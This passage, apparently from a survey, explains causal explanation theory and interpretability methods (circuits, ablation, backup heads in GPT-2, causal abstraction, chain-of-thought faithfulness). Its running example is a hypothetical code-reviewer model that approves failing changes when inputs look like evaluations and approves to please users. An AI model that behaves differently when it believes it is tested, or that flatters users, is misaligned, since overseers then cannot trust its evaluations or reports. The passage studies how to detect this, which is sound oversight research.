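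A fact is an actual cause in this theory if it belongs to a minimal explanation of this kind and at least one alternative to the fact would not have given an explanation that is at least as good. Suppose a fire sets off sprinklers, which save the building. The fire guarantees that the building survives, as long as the sprinklers work. But the fire is not a cause of the building's survival, because the only alternative, no fire, would have guaranteed survival without relying on the sprinklers.

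This definition handles S better in the network with two routes. T and E guarantee that the test route opens and that the model approves. T and S also guarantee approval, but not by any fixed steps, because E determines which route opens. {T, S} therefore isn't an explanation in Beckers's sense, and S isn't a cause. Halpern's SC3 ignores the steps, so {T, S} passes his test. For the inputs alone, Beckers's definition counts T, E and S as causes, in agreement with the NESS test. *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers 2025) gives a new definition, based on how people communicate and learn causal models, whose verdicts are almost the same as this one's.

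The drawback is that changing such a cause may not change the outcome, as Beckers acknowledges. Suppose a loan applicant earns 250,000 and has savings of 125,000. That income is an actual cause of the approval because it guarantees the loan by itself, while an income of 200,000 would not. But the bank would have approved this applicant at any income, because the initial deposit was large enough. Someone investigating a harmful output usually wants to know what would have prevented it, and would still need a contrastive explanation or the but-for test to find out.

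## Circuits and backup components inside the network

To repair the code reviewer, an engineer has to know which facts about the input and which parts of the network produced an approval. Interpretability researchers usually try to identify those parts by finding a circuit, a subset of the network's components that they claim produces a given behaviour. The components may be single neurons or larger units, such as the attention heads that move information between positions in a text.

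A circuit claim is a claim that some of a network's components are sufficient for its behavior on certain inputs. In a simplified version of the notation in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026), f_G(x) is the whole network's output on input x, and f_C(x | rest = α) is the output when only the components in C run normally and all the others are fixed at the values α. The circuit C is faithful if the two outputs stay close on the inputs of interest. This resembles an abductive explanation with components in place of input features, except that someone has to choose what replaces the other components' normal outputs.

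Researchers make this choice whenever they ablate a component, which means removing its contribution. They may set its output to zero or to its average over many inputs, or use activation patching, which copies in the value from a run on another input. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) gives the example of a model that continues "The manager" with "is" and "The managers" with "are". Copying one component's activation from the plural run into the singular one shows how far that component moves the model's preference towards "are". Replacing one component this way tests whether the output depends on it, while replacing everything outside a circuit tests whether the circuit is enough to produce the output.

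Setting a component to zero may give it a value that it otherwise never takes. Setting it to its average can have the same problem. Mueller gives the example of two neurons whose joint activations always lie on a circle. Their average is the centre of the circle, which never occurs.

The choice can determine whether a circuit passes. Take the version of the code reviewer with two internal routes, a test route for apparent evaluations and a user route for other inputs. Suppose an engineer claims that the test route alone is the circuit for decisions on apparent evaluations. If we fix the user route as closed, the circuit matches the model in all four rows with apparent evaluations. If we instead copy the user route's value from an input where it was open, the circuit approves a change whose tests fail, so the claim is false. If the claim is extended to all eight rows, it is false even with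 the user route closed, because the circuit then rejects changes that the model approves to please the user.

### Circuits with a proof

Researchers normally check a circuit on a sample of inputs and with one kind of replacement value. Hadad and colleagues define two guarantees that cover a whole region Z. A circuit is input-robust if

∀z ∈ Z: ‖f_C(z | rest = α) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ

so that, for a fixed α, the circuit's output stays within a tolerance δ of the network's on every input in the region. It is patching-robust if

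∀α ∈ H(Z): ‖f_C(x | rest = α) − f_G(x)‖ ≤ δ

where H(Z) contains every combination of values that the other components take on inputs in Z. Here the input x stays the same and the replacement values vary.

To prove input-robustness, Hadad and colleagues place a copy of the circuit beside the full network, feed both the same input, and use a verifier to check whether their outputs can ever differ by more than δ. For patching-robustness, the copy runs on x while the full network runs on a varying input and supplies the replacement values.

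Hadad and colleagues tested the method on four small image networks. Each circuit had to account for only three images, which in the classification tasks came from the same class. The algorithm started with the whole network and tried to remove components one at a time, much like the deletion algorithm for abductive explanations. One version accepted a removal if the circuit still matched the network on the three images. The other accepted it only if the verifier proved a match throughout a small region around each image. They then used the verifier to check the first version's circuits over the same regions.

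| Images | Components in network | Sampled circuit | Sampled circuits that were robust | Verified circuit | Time, sampled and verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 72 | 16.5 components | 46.5% | 19.2 components | 0.23 and 2,971 seconds |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 0.31 and 612 seconds |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 0.11 and 991 seconds |
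| Runway images (TaxiNet) | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 0.01 and 180 seconds |

All the verified circuits were robust, as the method guarantees, and on average they needed at most about three more components. The regions were so small that the altered photographs looked almost identical to the originals. Most sampled circuits therefore matched the network on the images researchers had tested but failed on some nearly identical ones.

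How often the circuits failed depends on what counts as a match. For the results in the table, a classification circuit had to reproduce the network's score for the correct class to within a set tolerance. When Hadad and colleagues instead required the correct class to keep at least half its lead over the runner-up, 73% of the sampled digit circuits were robust.

A wider region makes the guarantee more useful, but the verified circuit then includes more of the network and so does less to explain it. When each pixel in the digit images could vary five times as much, none of the sampled circuits was robust, and the verified ones grew to 29 of the network's 31 components on average.

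Replacement values caused similar failures. When the algorithm used zeros or averages as replacement values, the circuits it found were patching-robust in only 33% to 63% of cases, depending on the network.

These proofs cover small vision networks, the largest of which had 72 components at the level of detail Hadad and colleagues chose. The researchers list transformers, the design behind current language models, among the major remaining challenges for verifiers. Overseers of large language models will therefore usually have to rely on sampled tests, which often failed even in these small networks.

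### Four grades of minimality

A faithful circuit can contain parts that do nothing, since the whole network is always faithful to itself. Researchers therefore look for minimal circuits, but "minimal" can mean several things. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four grades with a toy network that has two yes-or-no inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six components:

- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂
- v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂, which is always 0

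The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or", which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network combines all six components with ⊕. The duplicates cancel out, so the network always outputs x₂. A removed component counts as 0, and a circuit is faithful if it outputs x₂ for every input.

| Grade | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of the components breaks the circuit | {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅} |
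| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | {v₁, v₂, v₃} |
| Subset-minimal | No smaller part of it is faithful | {v₂, v₄} |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit anywhere in the network has fewer components | {v₁} |

The example for the weakest grade also meets the next one, because removing any one of its five components changes the output. The full network is a better example of the weakest grade, because v₆ can be removed without changing the output but v₁ can't.

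Local minimality can mislead an engineer who tests components one at a time. Removing any single component from {v₁, v₂, v₃} makes the circuit unfaithful, so each one looks essential. But v₁ is faithful by itself, because v₂ and v₃ only cancel each other out.

The example also shows that a network can have several faithful circuits with no redundant parts. {v₁} and {v₂, v₄} are both such circuits, yet they have no component in common. As with abductive explanations, a component's absence from one minimal set doesn't show that it plays no part in the behaviour, so an engineer who found only {v₁} could not rule out v₂ and v₄.

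For abductive explanations, one pass of the deletion algorithm is enough to reach a subset-minimal answer, because fixing more features never breaks a guarantee. Hadad and colleagues call this property monotonicity, and circuits often lack it. In the toy network, {v₁} is faithful but {v₁, v₂} isn't. They prove that faithfulness is monotonic if three conditions hold:

1. The circuit must match the network on every input in a region, whatever replacement values the other components take from a second region.
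2. The second region contains the first.
3. Any values that two sets of components can take separately, they can also take together.

The last condition is hard to meet in a real network, because a single input determines the values of all the components at once.

Where monotonicity does hold, circuits have a counterpart in blocking sets, which are groups of components whose replacement breaks the faithfulness of the full network. Hadad and colleagues prove that the smallest set of components that shares a member with every blocking set is a cardinally minimal circuit. The same duality links abductive and contrastive explanations. Here it connects the two uses of ablation, which are finding components that are enough for a behaviour and finding groups of components it can't do without.

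In practice, Hadad and colleagues' algorithm checked blocking sets of up to three components, which took thousands of verifier calls for each image even in the digit network. One run returned an empty circuit, which they left out of their results. The replacement values came from images almost identical to the original, so they probably carried nearly all the information that the components would have supplied. An empty circuit can therefore pass the test if the replacement values differ too little from the original ones.

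### Causes that single ablations miss

If two components, A and B, overdetermine an output, each is a circuit by itself, and the only minimal blocking set is {A, B}. Ablating one component at a time misses both, because the other still produces the output.

Mueller argues that interpretability research has this problem in general, because it relies on the but-for test. Neural networks contain a lot of redundancy, and two components can mask each other's effects without being exact duplicates. If both push a third component towards its maximum, each has a large effect alone and a small one when the other is present. For example, a component that detects geographical terms and one that detects political terms might both make the model more likely to name a country. On a narrow set of questions they would look interchangeable, and ablation could miss both.

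Mueller recommends testing sets of components, using more varied inputs, and activating components as well as removing them. If A and B are both inactive, switching on A produces the output and so reveals a cause that ablation missed. Testing every set is impossible in a large network, so Mueller suggests searches that build up a set step by step.

It isn't clear how often full redundancy occurs. Mueller concedes that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components support the same output, their effects usually add up, so removing one still makes a measurable difference. That difference can still fall below the threshold a researcher uses to decide which components to keep, in which case the researcher discards a component that contributes to the output.

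Another problem is that dependence is not transitive. In an example that Mueller takes from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, the hiker ducks, and the hiker survives. The survival depends on the ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder. But the survival doesn't depend on the boulder, since the hiker would also have lived if it had never moved. An arrow in a circuit diagram therefore supports a claim about the two components it joins. It supports a claim about the whole chain only under further conditions, for example if everything passes through a bottleneck that the first component fully controls.

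Researchers who keep only components that affect the final output can fail to explain how an intermediate step arises. Mueller found an example in Pythia-70M, a small language model. An earlier circuit for continuing numbered lists included a feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but the circuit didn't show where that feature came from. When Mueller measured effects on the feature itself instead of on the model's answer, he found that features for particular numbers fed into features for lists of numbers, which fed into features for increasing sequences. Including every such local link would make a circuit unreadable, so researchers have to decide how much of the chain the reader needs.

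### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

The best-documented case of a hidden cause comes from GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Researchers mapped the circuit for this task. It includes three attention heads called name-movers, which help write the correct name to the output, and eight others labelled backups.

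*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured the margin between the model's scores for the correct name and the other name. This margin averaged 2.57 in the intact model.

| Heads removed | Sum of the drops from removing each head alone | Drop from removing them together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name-movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing the name-mover heads does little damage because the backup heads compensate. McGrath and colleagues named this self-repair the Hydra effect. Either group looks unimportant when removed alone, but removing both does almost twice as much damage as would be expected from the individual effects.

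Mueller classes backup heads as a case of preemption, like Billy's rock, and expects ablation to find the primary component but not the backup. This only works if the backup compensates incompletely, because a perfect backup would hide both. Halpern's definition handles preemption by holding the backup at its actual value, and Gong and colleagues ran essentially this test. They removed the name-movers while freezing the backups at their outputs from the intact run, and the margin fell by 0.57 more than when they removed the name-movers alone. By this measure, the name-movers contributed about 0.85 to the margin, three times the drop from simple removal.

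The verdict also depends on which fact we want to explain. The eleven heads helped to produce a margin of 2.57. But if the fact is that the model chose "Mary", removing all eleven usually doesn't change it, since the model still preferred the correct name on about 71% of prompts without them.

Gong and colleagues developed a method called conditional co-ablation to find backups. It scores each head u by how much the effect of removing it grows after the removal of a primary set S, here the name-movers:

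comp(u) = 𝓔(effect of removing u after S is gone) − 𝓔(effect of removing u from the intact model)

where 𝓔 measures how strongly a change in the model's scores affects its predicted probabilities.

Looking at heads one by one in the intact model can't always work. Suppose the output is q + (1 − q)b, where q is 1 when the primary set is present and 0 otherwise, and b is the backup's activation. While q is 1, changing b has no effect, so b looks like a component with no connection to the output, even though the output equals b when q is 0.

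On the GPT-2 circuit, the method scored 0.941 for ranking the documented backups above other heads, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The best of the standard attribution methods, which estimate each head's importance in the intact model, scored 0.665. Measuring removal effects only after the name-movers were gone gave 0.758, so most of the gain came from comparing the effects with and without the name-movers. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other groups of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the score fell to about 0.40, so the result depends on which heads they remove and not just on the amount of damage.

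The ranking is less useful for identifying the backups, since only four of its top eight heads were documented backups. It also requires someone to supply the primary set, and GPT-2 small is the only model with documented backups to check against. In tests on four groups of heads, the scores correlated only weakly with how much repair each head did (average rank correlation 0.12).

Gong and colleagues also tested whether a circuit responds to damage as the full model does. When the name-movers were removed, the response of a circuit without the backups differed from the full model's by 0.47. Adding the method's top eight heads reduced the difference to 0.24. Adding heads chosen only for their large effects after the removal reduced it to 0.18, but removing those heads reproduced the effect of removing the real backups much less well. A circuit can therefore score better on this completeness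 test while containing the wrong components.

### Switches or counterweights

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that backup components seem to switch on when another component fails because of how researchers look for them. Researchers remove a component and see what changes. Comparing only two conditions, present and absent, can't distinguish a backup that switches on from one that responds gradually as the other component is weakened.

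Ahmad and colleagues instead vary the strength of the primary signal, which they call the dose λ. They take two matched prompts with opposite answers. At λ = 1 the primary component has its normal value, at λ = −1 it has its value from the other prompt, and at λ = 0 it is halfway between. They then measure how much a later component r contributes to the answer at each dose, and fit the line

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

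If r switched on only after a failure, its contribution would stay flat and then rise as the primary signal weakened. A steady slope means r always responds to the primary signal, even in the intact model. The paper calls r a counterweight if its slope γ_r is negative, meaning r contributes more as the primary signal weakens.

In GPT-2 small, Ahmad and colleagues varied two of the name-movers and measured the ten circuit heads in later layers. Seven followed the line, and all seven were counterweights. Earlier work had labelled five of them backups. The other two were the third name-mover and a head that suppresses whatever word the model is about to predict. The suppressing head had by far the steepest slope. Two other heads labelled as backups showed no measurable response. In four larger models that judged statements true or false, 68 of 81 components followed the line, and 52 of those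 were counterweights.

The evidence that the response is gradual is stronger than the evidence that it is linear. Ahmad and colleagues checked their fits at doses between the fitted ones, and in the larger models a curve predicted the responses better than the line did. They also point out that ten heads in one model can't show how far the result generalises.

A counterweight can support the correct answer even in the intact model. Gong and colleagues found that the eight backups contributed 0.57 directly to the margin before any removal and 1.68 after it. These heads seem to support the answer throughout, but less strongly while the name-movers are active.

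This weakens the preemption reading. In standard preemption, the backup is off and contributes nothing, just as Billy's rock never touches the bottle. Suppose instead that a primary part contributes P = 1 and a counterweight contributes B = 0.8 − 0.6P, so the total is 1.2. Removing the primary part raises B to 0.8, so the total falls by only 0.4. Holding B at its actual value of 0.2 still recovers the primary part's full contribution, because removing that part then lowers the total by 1.

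The verdict on B is different, because B contributed 0.2 to the actual output. If we are explaining the exact total, B is a cause. But if we are explaining only why the total exceeded 0.5, B is not part of any cause under Halpern's 2015 definition, since P alone was enough and removing P while holding B fixed prevents the outcome. An engineer who thinks of B as a dormant backup might report that it played no part, which would be false for the exact total.

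Standing counterweights are better for oversight than dormant switches because researchers may be able to find them before anything fails. The proof by Gong and colleagues covers fully dormant backups and measurements of one component at a time. In the intact GPT-2, ranking heads by how closely their activity tracked the name-movers' activity scored 0.93, almost as high as conditional co-ablation. Ahmad and colleagues also found that the network's weights partly predicted which of the ten heads would respond most strongly. Researchers still need to intervene to confirm a candidate. The two labelled backups that didn't respond might be dormant switches, or they might respond only when the third name-mover is also removed.

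Their account also explains why replacement values matter so much. Replacing a component with its average applies a different dose on each prompt, so "we removed the head" describes a range of interventions, some much stronger than others. For one name-mover, averaging put 8% of prompt pairs outside the range where the line holds, and for the other, 40%.

### What a circuit claim has to state

A complete circuit claim includes its domain, the values that replace everything outside the circuit, the circuit's grade of minimality, and what happens to the behaviour when the circuit is disabled. If the outputs are numbers, it also includes a tolerance.

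For the code reviewer with two routes, a complete claim might read: "On inputs that look like evaluations, the test route alone reproduces every decision, even when the user route's value is replaced with its value from any other such input. No smaller circuit does this. If the test route is disabled, no backup takes over, and the model rejects the code change on every such input."

An engineer could use the longer report to predict that disabling the test route would stop the model from approving changes in apparent evaluations, but would not affect changes it approves in real work because the user wants them approved. An engineer who read only the shorter report, "The test route produces the approvals", would not learn of this limit. Both reports assume that someone has correctly identified a group of activations as the test route, which no ablation result establishes by itself.

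## Choosing the variables an explanation is stated in

All four notions of explanation start with a list of variables and pick out the ones that mattered, so a factor missing from the list can't appear in the explanation. An engineer who calls some activations "the test route", for example, has already chosen a variable.

Suppose a researcher studying the code reviewer records whether the tests pass (T), whether the user wants a yes (S) and what the model decides, but never thinks of recording whether the input looks like an evaluation (E). For the approval in the first row, where all three are true, the notions give these results:

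| Notion | E listed | E left out, all inputs | E left out, apparent evaluations only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abductive explanations | {T, E} and {T, S} | {T, S} | {T} |
| NESS test | T, E and S | T and S | T |
| Mackie's four claims | T | T and S | T |
| Actual causes (2015), inputs only | {T} and {S, E} | {T} | {T} |

Nothing in the last two columns shows that a factor is missing. Leaving out E also changes two verdicts on S, compared with including all inputs. S becomes a cause under Mackie's account, because "T and S" is now the only sufficient condition on the list. Under Halpern's definition, S is no longer part of any cause, because E is now one of the outside factors that make up the context, and the definition doesn't allow interventions on those.

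With a mixed set of inputs, the researcher might notice that the second and sixth rows have the same values of T and S but different decisions, though they could easily dismiss this as randomness in a language model. With only apparent evaluations, T predicts every decision, so the researcher would see no such discrepancy. A developer could leave out a variable deliberately to get a more flattering explanation.

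### Matching activations to an algorithm

Adding E to the list isn't simple either, because researchers have to show that some of the network's activations play the role that E plays in the rule. The most developed way to test this is causal abstraction, which compares a detailed causal model of the network with a simple causal model of an algorithm. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain it with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z:

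1. Write down an algorithm that the network might follow. Here, it computes a partial sum, x + y, and then adds z.
2. Propose a map from activations to the algorithm's variables. Here, the activations at some location L hold the partial sum.
3. Test the map with interchange interventions. Each one copies the activations at L from a run on one input into a run on another, and makes the same exchange in the algorithm.

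The input (1, 2, 3) normally gives 6. If we replace its partial sum with the one from (4, 5, 6), the algorithm gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, so the network should also give 12 when we replace its activations at L with those from (4, 5, 6). An answer of 6 would mean that the replacement had no effect, and 15 would suggest that L already held the total of all three numbers. An answer of 9 would fit L holding only the first number (4 + 2 + 3) or only the second (1 + 5 + 3), so we would need another pair of inputs to tell which.

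The hypothesis holds exactly if, for every pair of inputs a and a′,

algorithm(a, with the partial sum from a′) = network(a, with L from a′)

For numbers from 0 to 9, this means a million ordered pairs. Researchers usually test a sample and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of exchanges where the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. This is a stricter use of activation patching because the algorithm predicts the exact result of each patch.

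*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions is not enough to determine where the network represents each variable. The usual definition therefore also requires an alignment, which assigns each of the algorithm's variables its own group of activations and a rule for reading the variable's value from those activations.

Hypotheses can fail this test. Geiger and colleagues also studied models that predict whether one sentence follows from another. One based on BERT, a language model, was right 88% of the time and partly matched an algorithm taken from logic, while a simpler network was right 46% of the time and didn't match it.

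An account with almost no content can also get a perfect score. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10 and tested several accounts of each layer. They could locate each number separately up to layer 4, but only the total at layer 11. In between, the account in which the network adds x and y first fitted better than those that start with a different pair, but it still failed for some inputs. The only account that scored perfectly in every layer has one variable, which holds the total that the network outputs. It leaves out every step of the addition. Pîslar and colleagues respond by using different accounts for different inputs. This describes the network more accurately, but some inputs may be left with only the account that omits the addition steps.

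### Many accounts of one small network

More than one account may pass these tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for rival accounts in a network small enough to search exhaustively. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed the "exclusive or" of two inputs.

They first looked for circuits and then tried to interpret the neurons in them as logic gates. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total. They then started from an algorithm and searched for activations that matched it. They tried only two algorithms but found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, with some for each algorithm.

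These accounts can contradict each other about what the network does. "Exclusive or" can be defined as "at least one, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". An algorithm based on the first definition has a step that detects when both inputs are on, while one based on the second doesn't need that step. By contrast, {T, E} and {T, S} are both true explanations of the same approval. Méloux and colleagues also count the same algorithm in two places as a conflict, which seems too strict, since a network could hold the same information twice.

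The problem grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of mappings from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping. Training a network on up to four tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, but adding more than four made no clear further difference. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

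Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. An overseer who wants to forecast the code reviewer's approvals could use any account that forecasts them well. But an overseer who asks whether the model consulted the user's wishes needs more than accurate forecasts, because one passing account may include that step while another omits it.

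### How much freedom the map should have

Networks usually spread a piece of information over many neurons, so researchers often recombine the activations before looking for variables. They usually apply a rotation, trained to make the exchanges match the algorithm as closely as possible. The definition of causal abstraction also allows more complex maps.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that causal abstraction becomes trivial if the map is unrestricted. Any algorithm for a task then fits any network that solves the task, provided the network is large enough to accommodate the algorithm and meets some technical conditions, mainly that different inputs always produce different activations and that every output can be reached from every layer. Roughly, an unrestricted map can work like a lookup table, identifying each input from its activations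 and rearranging them so that every exchange gives the answer the algorithm requires.

They also trained such maps on language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, using the same kind of name-completion task as the GPT-2 circuit with backup heads. The algorithm tracked the order in which the two names appeared. It reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on untrained models with random weights when the map was flexible and non-linear. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but a flexible map fitted almost perfectly at every stage. Linear maps fitted almost perfectly only once the model was fully trained.

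One reply is to allow only linear maps, on the view that networks encode concepts as directions in activation space. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) said they knew of no pretrained large language model that represented a causal variable non-linearly, though researchers had found non-linear representations in small recurrent networks. The restriction could therefore hide a real variable that a model encodes non-linearly.

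Linear maps can also find variables that the network doesn't use. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe how this happens when inputs differ along one direction in the network's activations, and moving the activations along a second, unrelated direction changes the output. A linear map can join the two, so that exchanging values along the first direction moves the activations along the second. They demonstrated this with a rule that no competent model of English follows, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. They found a map that made a language model respond to exchanges as if it followed the rule.

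A more worrying case involved a plausible variable. When Llama 3.1 8B adds 27 and 64, it might use an internal "carry the one" variable to get 91. Copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 should then change the answer to 81. The researchers couldn't find this variable with rotations, but they could with a slightly more flexible linear map, and copying its value between sums changed the answers as predicted, even for sums kept out of the map's training. Yet removing the two dimensions that the map used reduced the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Sutter, Yao and colleagues note that other components might have compensated for the removal, so this is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model doesn't use those dimensions.

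They supported this with a second check, in which they moved the activations to many points in the two dimensions and recorded the model's answers. The direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was perpendicular to the direction that changed the answer. By contrast, when they tested a genuine feature, whether a subject is singular or plural, the inputs already lay in the region that produced the matching verb.

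The same mistake could happen with the code reviewer. Suppose one direction separates inputs that look like evaluations from other inputs, and an unrelated direction pushes the model towards approval. A map that combined the two directions could seem to show that the model approves changes because they look like evaluations, even if the model never used the first direction.

Geiger, Harding and Icard reply differently to the 2025 theorem. They accept that a network implements an algorithm under any map that gives the right control over it, but deny that every such implementation explains much. They think a good explanation should also predict what the network will do with new inputs. The results partly support this. Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear map on one set of names, and its accuracy was low on another set. But the "carry the one" map had passed its test on new sums, so the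 new inputs must differ from the training inputs in ways that would expose a false account.

### Matching the claim to the intervention

Researchers also have to decide what they can claim from a successful exchange. As Joshi and colleagues argued with their refusal example, researchers can't infer the effect of an intervention from a correlation, or what would have happened on one particular run from an average effect.

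Joshi and colleagues also classified 186 claims in 50 papers by comparing the method with the verb used to describe the result. About half could be read as claiming more than the method supported. For example, a patching experiment might show that changing some activations changes the output, while the paper concludes that those activations "encode" a concept or are "the" circuit. This was a pilot study, and they attribute the gaps to the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than to unreliable findings.

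Researchers can sometimes make a model refuse more often by adding a direction to its activations. To show that the model has a refusal variable, they would need further evidence, such as the same effect on other kinds of input and little effect on unrelated behaviour.

Even the right kind of experiment can leave several answers open. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. A magnet will reveal the difference, but looking at the filings or weighing them won't. In the code reviewer, if every apparent evaluation were also short and tidy, comparing those inputs with ordinary ones couldn't separate E from tidiness. The researcher would also need long, messy evaluations and short, tidy pieces of real work.

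This also limits the pragmatic defence of non-unique explanations. Joshi and colleagues argue that success on one task is evidence about another only if it rules out internal explanations that would succeed on the first and fail on the second. An explanation that predicts approvals in what appear to be evaluations may be useful there but fail in real work.

### Choosing between accounts that pass

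When several explanations pass the same tests, Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest comparing their explanatory virtues, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They formally define most of these virtues. An explanation's accuracy is the probability it assigns to the data researchers already have, and its fruitfulness is the probability it assigns to data they collect later. Unification is how well an explanation connects separate observations. Simplicity can mean the number of things an explanation mentions, the length of its description, or the length of the shortest program that produces it, and these measures can rank explanations differently.

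An explanation is hard to vary if it is at a local maximum of

log(accuracy of H) − complexity of H

so that no small change improves the balance between fit and complexity. This counts against an account that someone has rescued by adding exceptions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important virtues for deciding between explanations.

The code reviewer example shows why we can't choose an explanation by simplicity alone. On apparent evaluations, the rule "it approves when the tests pass" fits every case, as the true rule does, and is simpler because it is shorter. But it is less fruitful once ordinary inputs are included, because it is right in only six of the table's eight rows. Listing the two exceptions could fix it, but a rule that mentions E also explains why they occur and would apply to new cases.

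The virtues don't guarantee a unique explanation either. Méloux and colleagues found that neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an explanation in favor of an entirely different one.

### "It believed it was being tested"

Suppose the engineer now reports that the model approved the change because it believed it was being tested. E can't represent this belief, because E describes the input and the belief is a state of the model. We need a new variable, B, and evidence that some of the network's activations correspond to it.

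Geiger, Harding and Icard use three conditions for saying that an internal state represents a property. The first is that the state carries information about the property. When the property is that the model is being tested, a probe could provide evidence of this if the inputs separate testing from features that often accompany it, such as tidy files.

The second condition is that the model uses this information. Researchers could test this by copying B from a run on ordinary work into a run on the second row, where the tests pass, the user doesn't want a yes and the input looks like an evaluation. This should turn the approval into a rejection. The first row can't provide this test, because the model approves that change whichever value B has. To guard against a parasite feature, researchers should also check that removing B disrupts decisions where T and S differ, and that copying B still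 has the predicted effect on unfamiliar kinds of evaluation.

The third condition is that the state can be wrong. Suppose a real request resembles a test, B is true, and the model follows the test results instead of the user's wishes. It is natural to call this a false belief, but a researcher could instead define B as "being tested, or receiving this particular request", which would fit the network better and remove the error. Geiger, Harding and Icard recognise that calling it an error means preferring a slightly less accurate account, perhaps because it is simpler.

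This evidence would show that the model represents being tested, which is the least that "believed" could mean. We could then apply the four notions to B as we did to E, and their results for the engineer's report would differ in the same ways.

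## When written reasoning is a cause of the answer

Overseers often rely on the text a model writes before it answers. Suppose the code reviewer writes "The tests pass, so I'll approve this change" and then approves it. Anyone can read that sentence, and a researcher can delete or edit it without working out what any activation represents. But people use it to support two claims that are easy to confuse, even though either can be true without the other. The first is that writing the sentence helped cause the approval, and the second is that the sentence gives the real reason for it.

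### How text and answer can be connected

The sentence and the approval could be connected in at least three ways:

- The text produces the answer. The model writes the sentence because the tests pass, and approves because of what it has written.
- The text and the answer share a hidden cause. The network's activations settle on approval before the model writes anything, and then lead to both the sentence and the approval.
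- Both routes run at once. The activations favour approval directly, and so does the sentence.

*Correlation or Causation* (2025) treats it as ideal when the written text causes the answer. If a hidden common cause produces both, the text is an explanation after the fact and may not agree with the answer. The paper concludes that language models most likely mix reasoning with explaining.

A reader can't tell from transcripts alone which of the three arrangements holds, because approval may follow the sentence every time in all of them. *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (2024) relies on interventions because structures that fit the same observations can respond differently when a researcher changes the text. The table applies the notions to the reviewer's sentence. In the last column, either route is enough for approval.

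| Question about the sentence | Text produces the answer | Hidden common cause | Both routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does approval always follow it? | yes | yes | yes |
| Would inserting it bring about approval? | yes | no | yes |
| Would deleting it prevent approval? | yes | no | no |
| Is it an actual cause (2015 definition)? | yes | no | part of a joint cause |

If a hidden common cause produces both the sentence and the answer, the sentence is like the factory hooters in Manchester, which reliably sound before London workers stop work but don't cause them to stop. The sentence can still give the true reason for the answer. For example, if the activations settled on approval because the tests passed, a sentence saying so is accurate even though deleting it would not change the answer.

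When both routes run, whether the sentence is part of a cause depends on which variables are listed. In an earlier example, the second route had no variable of its own, so the sentence was not part of any cause. Here the hidden route has its own variable. Changing both that variable and the sentence prevents approval, but changing either alone does not, so the two form a joint cause.

The hidden route might also be a backup that starts only when the sentence is missing. Researchers could then show that the sentence is a cause by itself by deleting it while keeping the backup off, but only if they have found the backup among the activations. If they can edit only the text, and the approval remains after they delete the sentence, they can't tell whether the sentence had no effect, was one of two sufficient routes, or was a cause with a backup.

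### Probabilities of sufficiency and necessity

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different texts and answers. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, therefore adapt Pearl's probabilistic versions of sufficiency and necessity. Let q be the question, S a chain of written steps s₁ to sₙ, A the model's answer and y the correct answer. The probability of sufficiency is

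PS(S, q) = P(A_do(S) = y | A ≠ y, S̄, q)

where do(S) means forcing the model to use the chain S. In words, if another chain S̄ led to a wrong answer, this is the probability that S would have led to the right one. The probability of necessity concerns a single step:

PN(S, s̄ₜ, q) = P(A_do(s₍<t₎, s̄ₜ, s′₍>t₎) ≠ y | A = y, S, q)

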